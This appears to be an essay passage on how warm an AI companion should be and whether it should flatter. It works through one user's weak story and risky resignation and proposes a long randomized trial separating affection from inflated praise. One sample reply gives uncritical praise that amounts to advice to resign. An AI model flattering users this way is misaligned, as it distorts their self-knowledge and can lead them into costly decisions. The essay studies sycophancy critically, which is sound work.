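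Some users may ask for inflated praise, and an adult has a good claim to get it as a game, but she should have to ask. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that the new Model Spec lets users tell a model to take a particular viewpoint but discourages the model from adopting one by guessing their preferences. A similar rule for praise would let Captain Laurent, the adoring ship's officer, call every page of a user's story a triumph while in character. If the user then asked whether to send the story to an agent, the companion would step out of character to answer.

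The default level of warmth matters because many people never change it. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found moderate warmth most appealing, so it's a sensible default. Pang and colleagues propose "relational friction" as a design principle for romantic companions. Honest disagreement would provide some friction without making the companion's affection conditional.

They also propose continuity, so that a company's updates don't suddenly change a companion's character. This can conflict with the need to fix a flattering model quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A company could correct the companion's ratings at once, tell users why they changed, and keep its jokes and pet names the same.

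### One conversation under each view

Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The following case is harder.

Late on Friday, a user sends her companion a short story that took her a year to write. It has one good scene, set in a kitchen, and an ending that doesn't work. She calls herself slow but thinks this is the best thing she has written. She plans to hand in her notice on Monday and write full time, and she has enough savings to last four months. When her sister told her to keep the job, she called her sister a coward who had never tried anything, and her sister hung up. She asks what the companion thinks.

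On Murray's view, the companion might reply: "I'm so proud of you. You call yourself slow, but I'd call you careful, and it shows in that kitchen scene. You have a real gift. You were fierce with your sister because this matters so much to you, and you're far too loving to leave it like that. Whatever you decide about Monday, I believe in you."

A reply based on Swann's work would start from the user's description of herself: "It did take you a year, and you're right that you work slowly. You also finished it, though you weren't sure you would. The kitchen scene works, but the ending doesn't yet. You were harsh with your sister. The last time that happened, you rang her the next day."

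Neff and Karney's ideal spouse might say: "I think the world of you, and I don't think this story shows you can live on your writing yet. The kitchen scene is very good. The ending needs another draft. It was unfair to call your sister a coward, especially when she may just be worried about your rent. Could you fix the ending before you decide about the job?"

Rogers would be slower to offer an opinion: "You finished something that took a year, and the person you most wanted to be pleased for you wasn't. It sounds like that hurt, and like you may not feel good about what you said to her. What would leaving the job mean to you?"

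The reply based on Murray's view is the most pleasant to receive, but acting on it is also the most dangerous. Although it doesn't mention resigning, "you have a real gift" amounts to advice to resign in this context. It also mentions none of the story's faults, so she can't use it to improve the ending.

The replies based on Swann's view and on Neff and Karney's contain almost the same facts, mainly because this user has a low opinion of her speed and knows she can be harsh. If she thought she was a genius, Swann's theory would predict that she wanted the companion to agree, and a designer who gave users what they wanted in this sense would build a flatterer. A companion based on Neff and Karney's view would still tell her that the ending didn't work.

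Rogers's question could uncover something the others miss. The user may answer that she can't bear her manager, in which case she needs a different job more than an opinion of her fiction. But she asked for an opinion, and she is resigning on Monday. If the companion keeps answering with questions, she may take its silence about the story as approval.

One of the two possible mistakes about the job is also more harmful than the other. If the companion is too pessimistic, she keeps her job for a few more months, revises the story and can still resign later. If it is too optimistic, she may run out of money and be unable to get the job back. This is a reason for caution even if the companion is quite unsure how good the story is.

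A cautious companion should still let her decide. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model can raise considerations a user might regret overlooking, for example before she sends an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A companion can ask how long her savings would last if the story didn't sell, but it shouldn't refuse to help with the resignation letter because it has concluded that she doesn't really want to leave.

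A companion can ask Rogers's question first and give Neff and Karney's assessment after the user answers. That would take only a couple of minutes and might make the assessment easier to hear.

### A trial that could separate the views

No existing trial shows which of these replies would be best for users over several months. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people who write, or are learning some other skill, to one of four companions.

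| | Accurate particulars | Inflated particulars |
|---|---|---|
| High general regard | Fond of the user and honest about her work | Fond of the user and full of praise for her work |
| Low general regard | Polite, neutral and honest about her work | Polite, neutral and full of praise for her work |

The low-regard companions should be neutral rather than unkind. Otherwise the trial would repeat the flaw in Cheng's live experiment, which compared flattery with condemnation. A fifth group with no companion would show whether any of the four companions was better than none.

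Researchers could then fit a model much like the one in Lackenbauer's experiment:

outcome = a + b × regard + c × accuracy + d × (regard × accuracy) + error

Regard is +1 if high and −1 if low, and accuracy is +1 if the particulars are accurate and −1 if they are inflated. Murray's view predicts that b, the coefficient on regard, is positive and that c, the coefficient on accuracy, is negative, at least for satisfaction, since inflated particulars would help too. Neff and Karney's view predicts that both are positive. Swann's view predicts that, for users with a low opinion of themselves, c is positive and b is small or even negative.

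This design can't separate Rogers's view from Neff and Karney's, because "high regard" could mean either liking or admiration. A study could separate them by using two versions of the high-regard companion, one that says "you're always welcome here" and another that says "you're a remarkable person". If Rogers was right, the first should make people more willing to admit mistakes than the second.

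Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure of success, so the trial should follow people for at least six months and measure four other things.

- Self-knowledge. Users predict the marks that independent editors will give several of their pieces. Researchers compare the predictions with the marks, checking both whether users are too optimistic and whether they rank their pieces correctly.
- Effort. Researchers count the drafts people complete and offer them a choice between easy and hard exercises, as Brummelman did with children's drawings.
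- Human relationships. A friend or relative reports how patient the user has been and how often they have met, so that the researchers don't depend on the user's own account.
- Ease of leaving. Everyone stops using the companion for two weeks. Researchers record how distressed people are, how many return early and how they spend the time.

Users could also back their predictions with money by choosing between a sure £10 and entering a piece in a contest that pays £40 if editors place it in the top quarter. To maximize her expected winnings, a user should enter only if she thinks her chance of winning is better than one in four. If people with the inflating companion enter more often but win less than a quarter of the time, their confidence has cost them money.

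The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size at the usual standard of significance, comparing two equal halves of the sample, researchers need roughly:

number of people = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Researchers would need about 3,100 people to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about as large as the drop in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. If nearly two-thirds dropped out, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, researchers would have to start with around 9,000. Detecting an effect twice as large would require a quarter as many people.

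In the closest existing trial, which Kirk and colleagues ran for four weeks, people found warmer models more engaging but got no measurable benefit to their psychological and social health. The trial varied something close to general regard but did not separately vary the accuracy of what the model told people about themselves or their work, so it can't show whether warmth is better or worse when honest criticism comes with it. A month may also be too short for someone to change her opinion of her writing or lose patience with her sister.

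Its method would still be useful. Researchers could try to set affection and praise separately by steering a model's internal activity, as Kirk did with warmth and Vennemeyer with praise. Because training for warmth sometimes makes models less accurate, they would need to give all the companions the same stories and check that the fond, honest companion is as honest as the neutral one. If it were less honest, they couldn't separate the effect of affection from the effect of inflated praise.

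Giving people inflated feedback for six months also raises an ethical problem. The researchers would have to exclude people at risk of mania or delusion, tell everyone in advance that some companions exaggerate, and give participants an honest assessment at the end. They should also step in if someone in an inflated group plans to quit a job. The advance warning might make people discount the praise, and the trial would then underestimate what an ordinary flattering companion does to users who haven't been warned.
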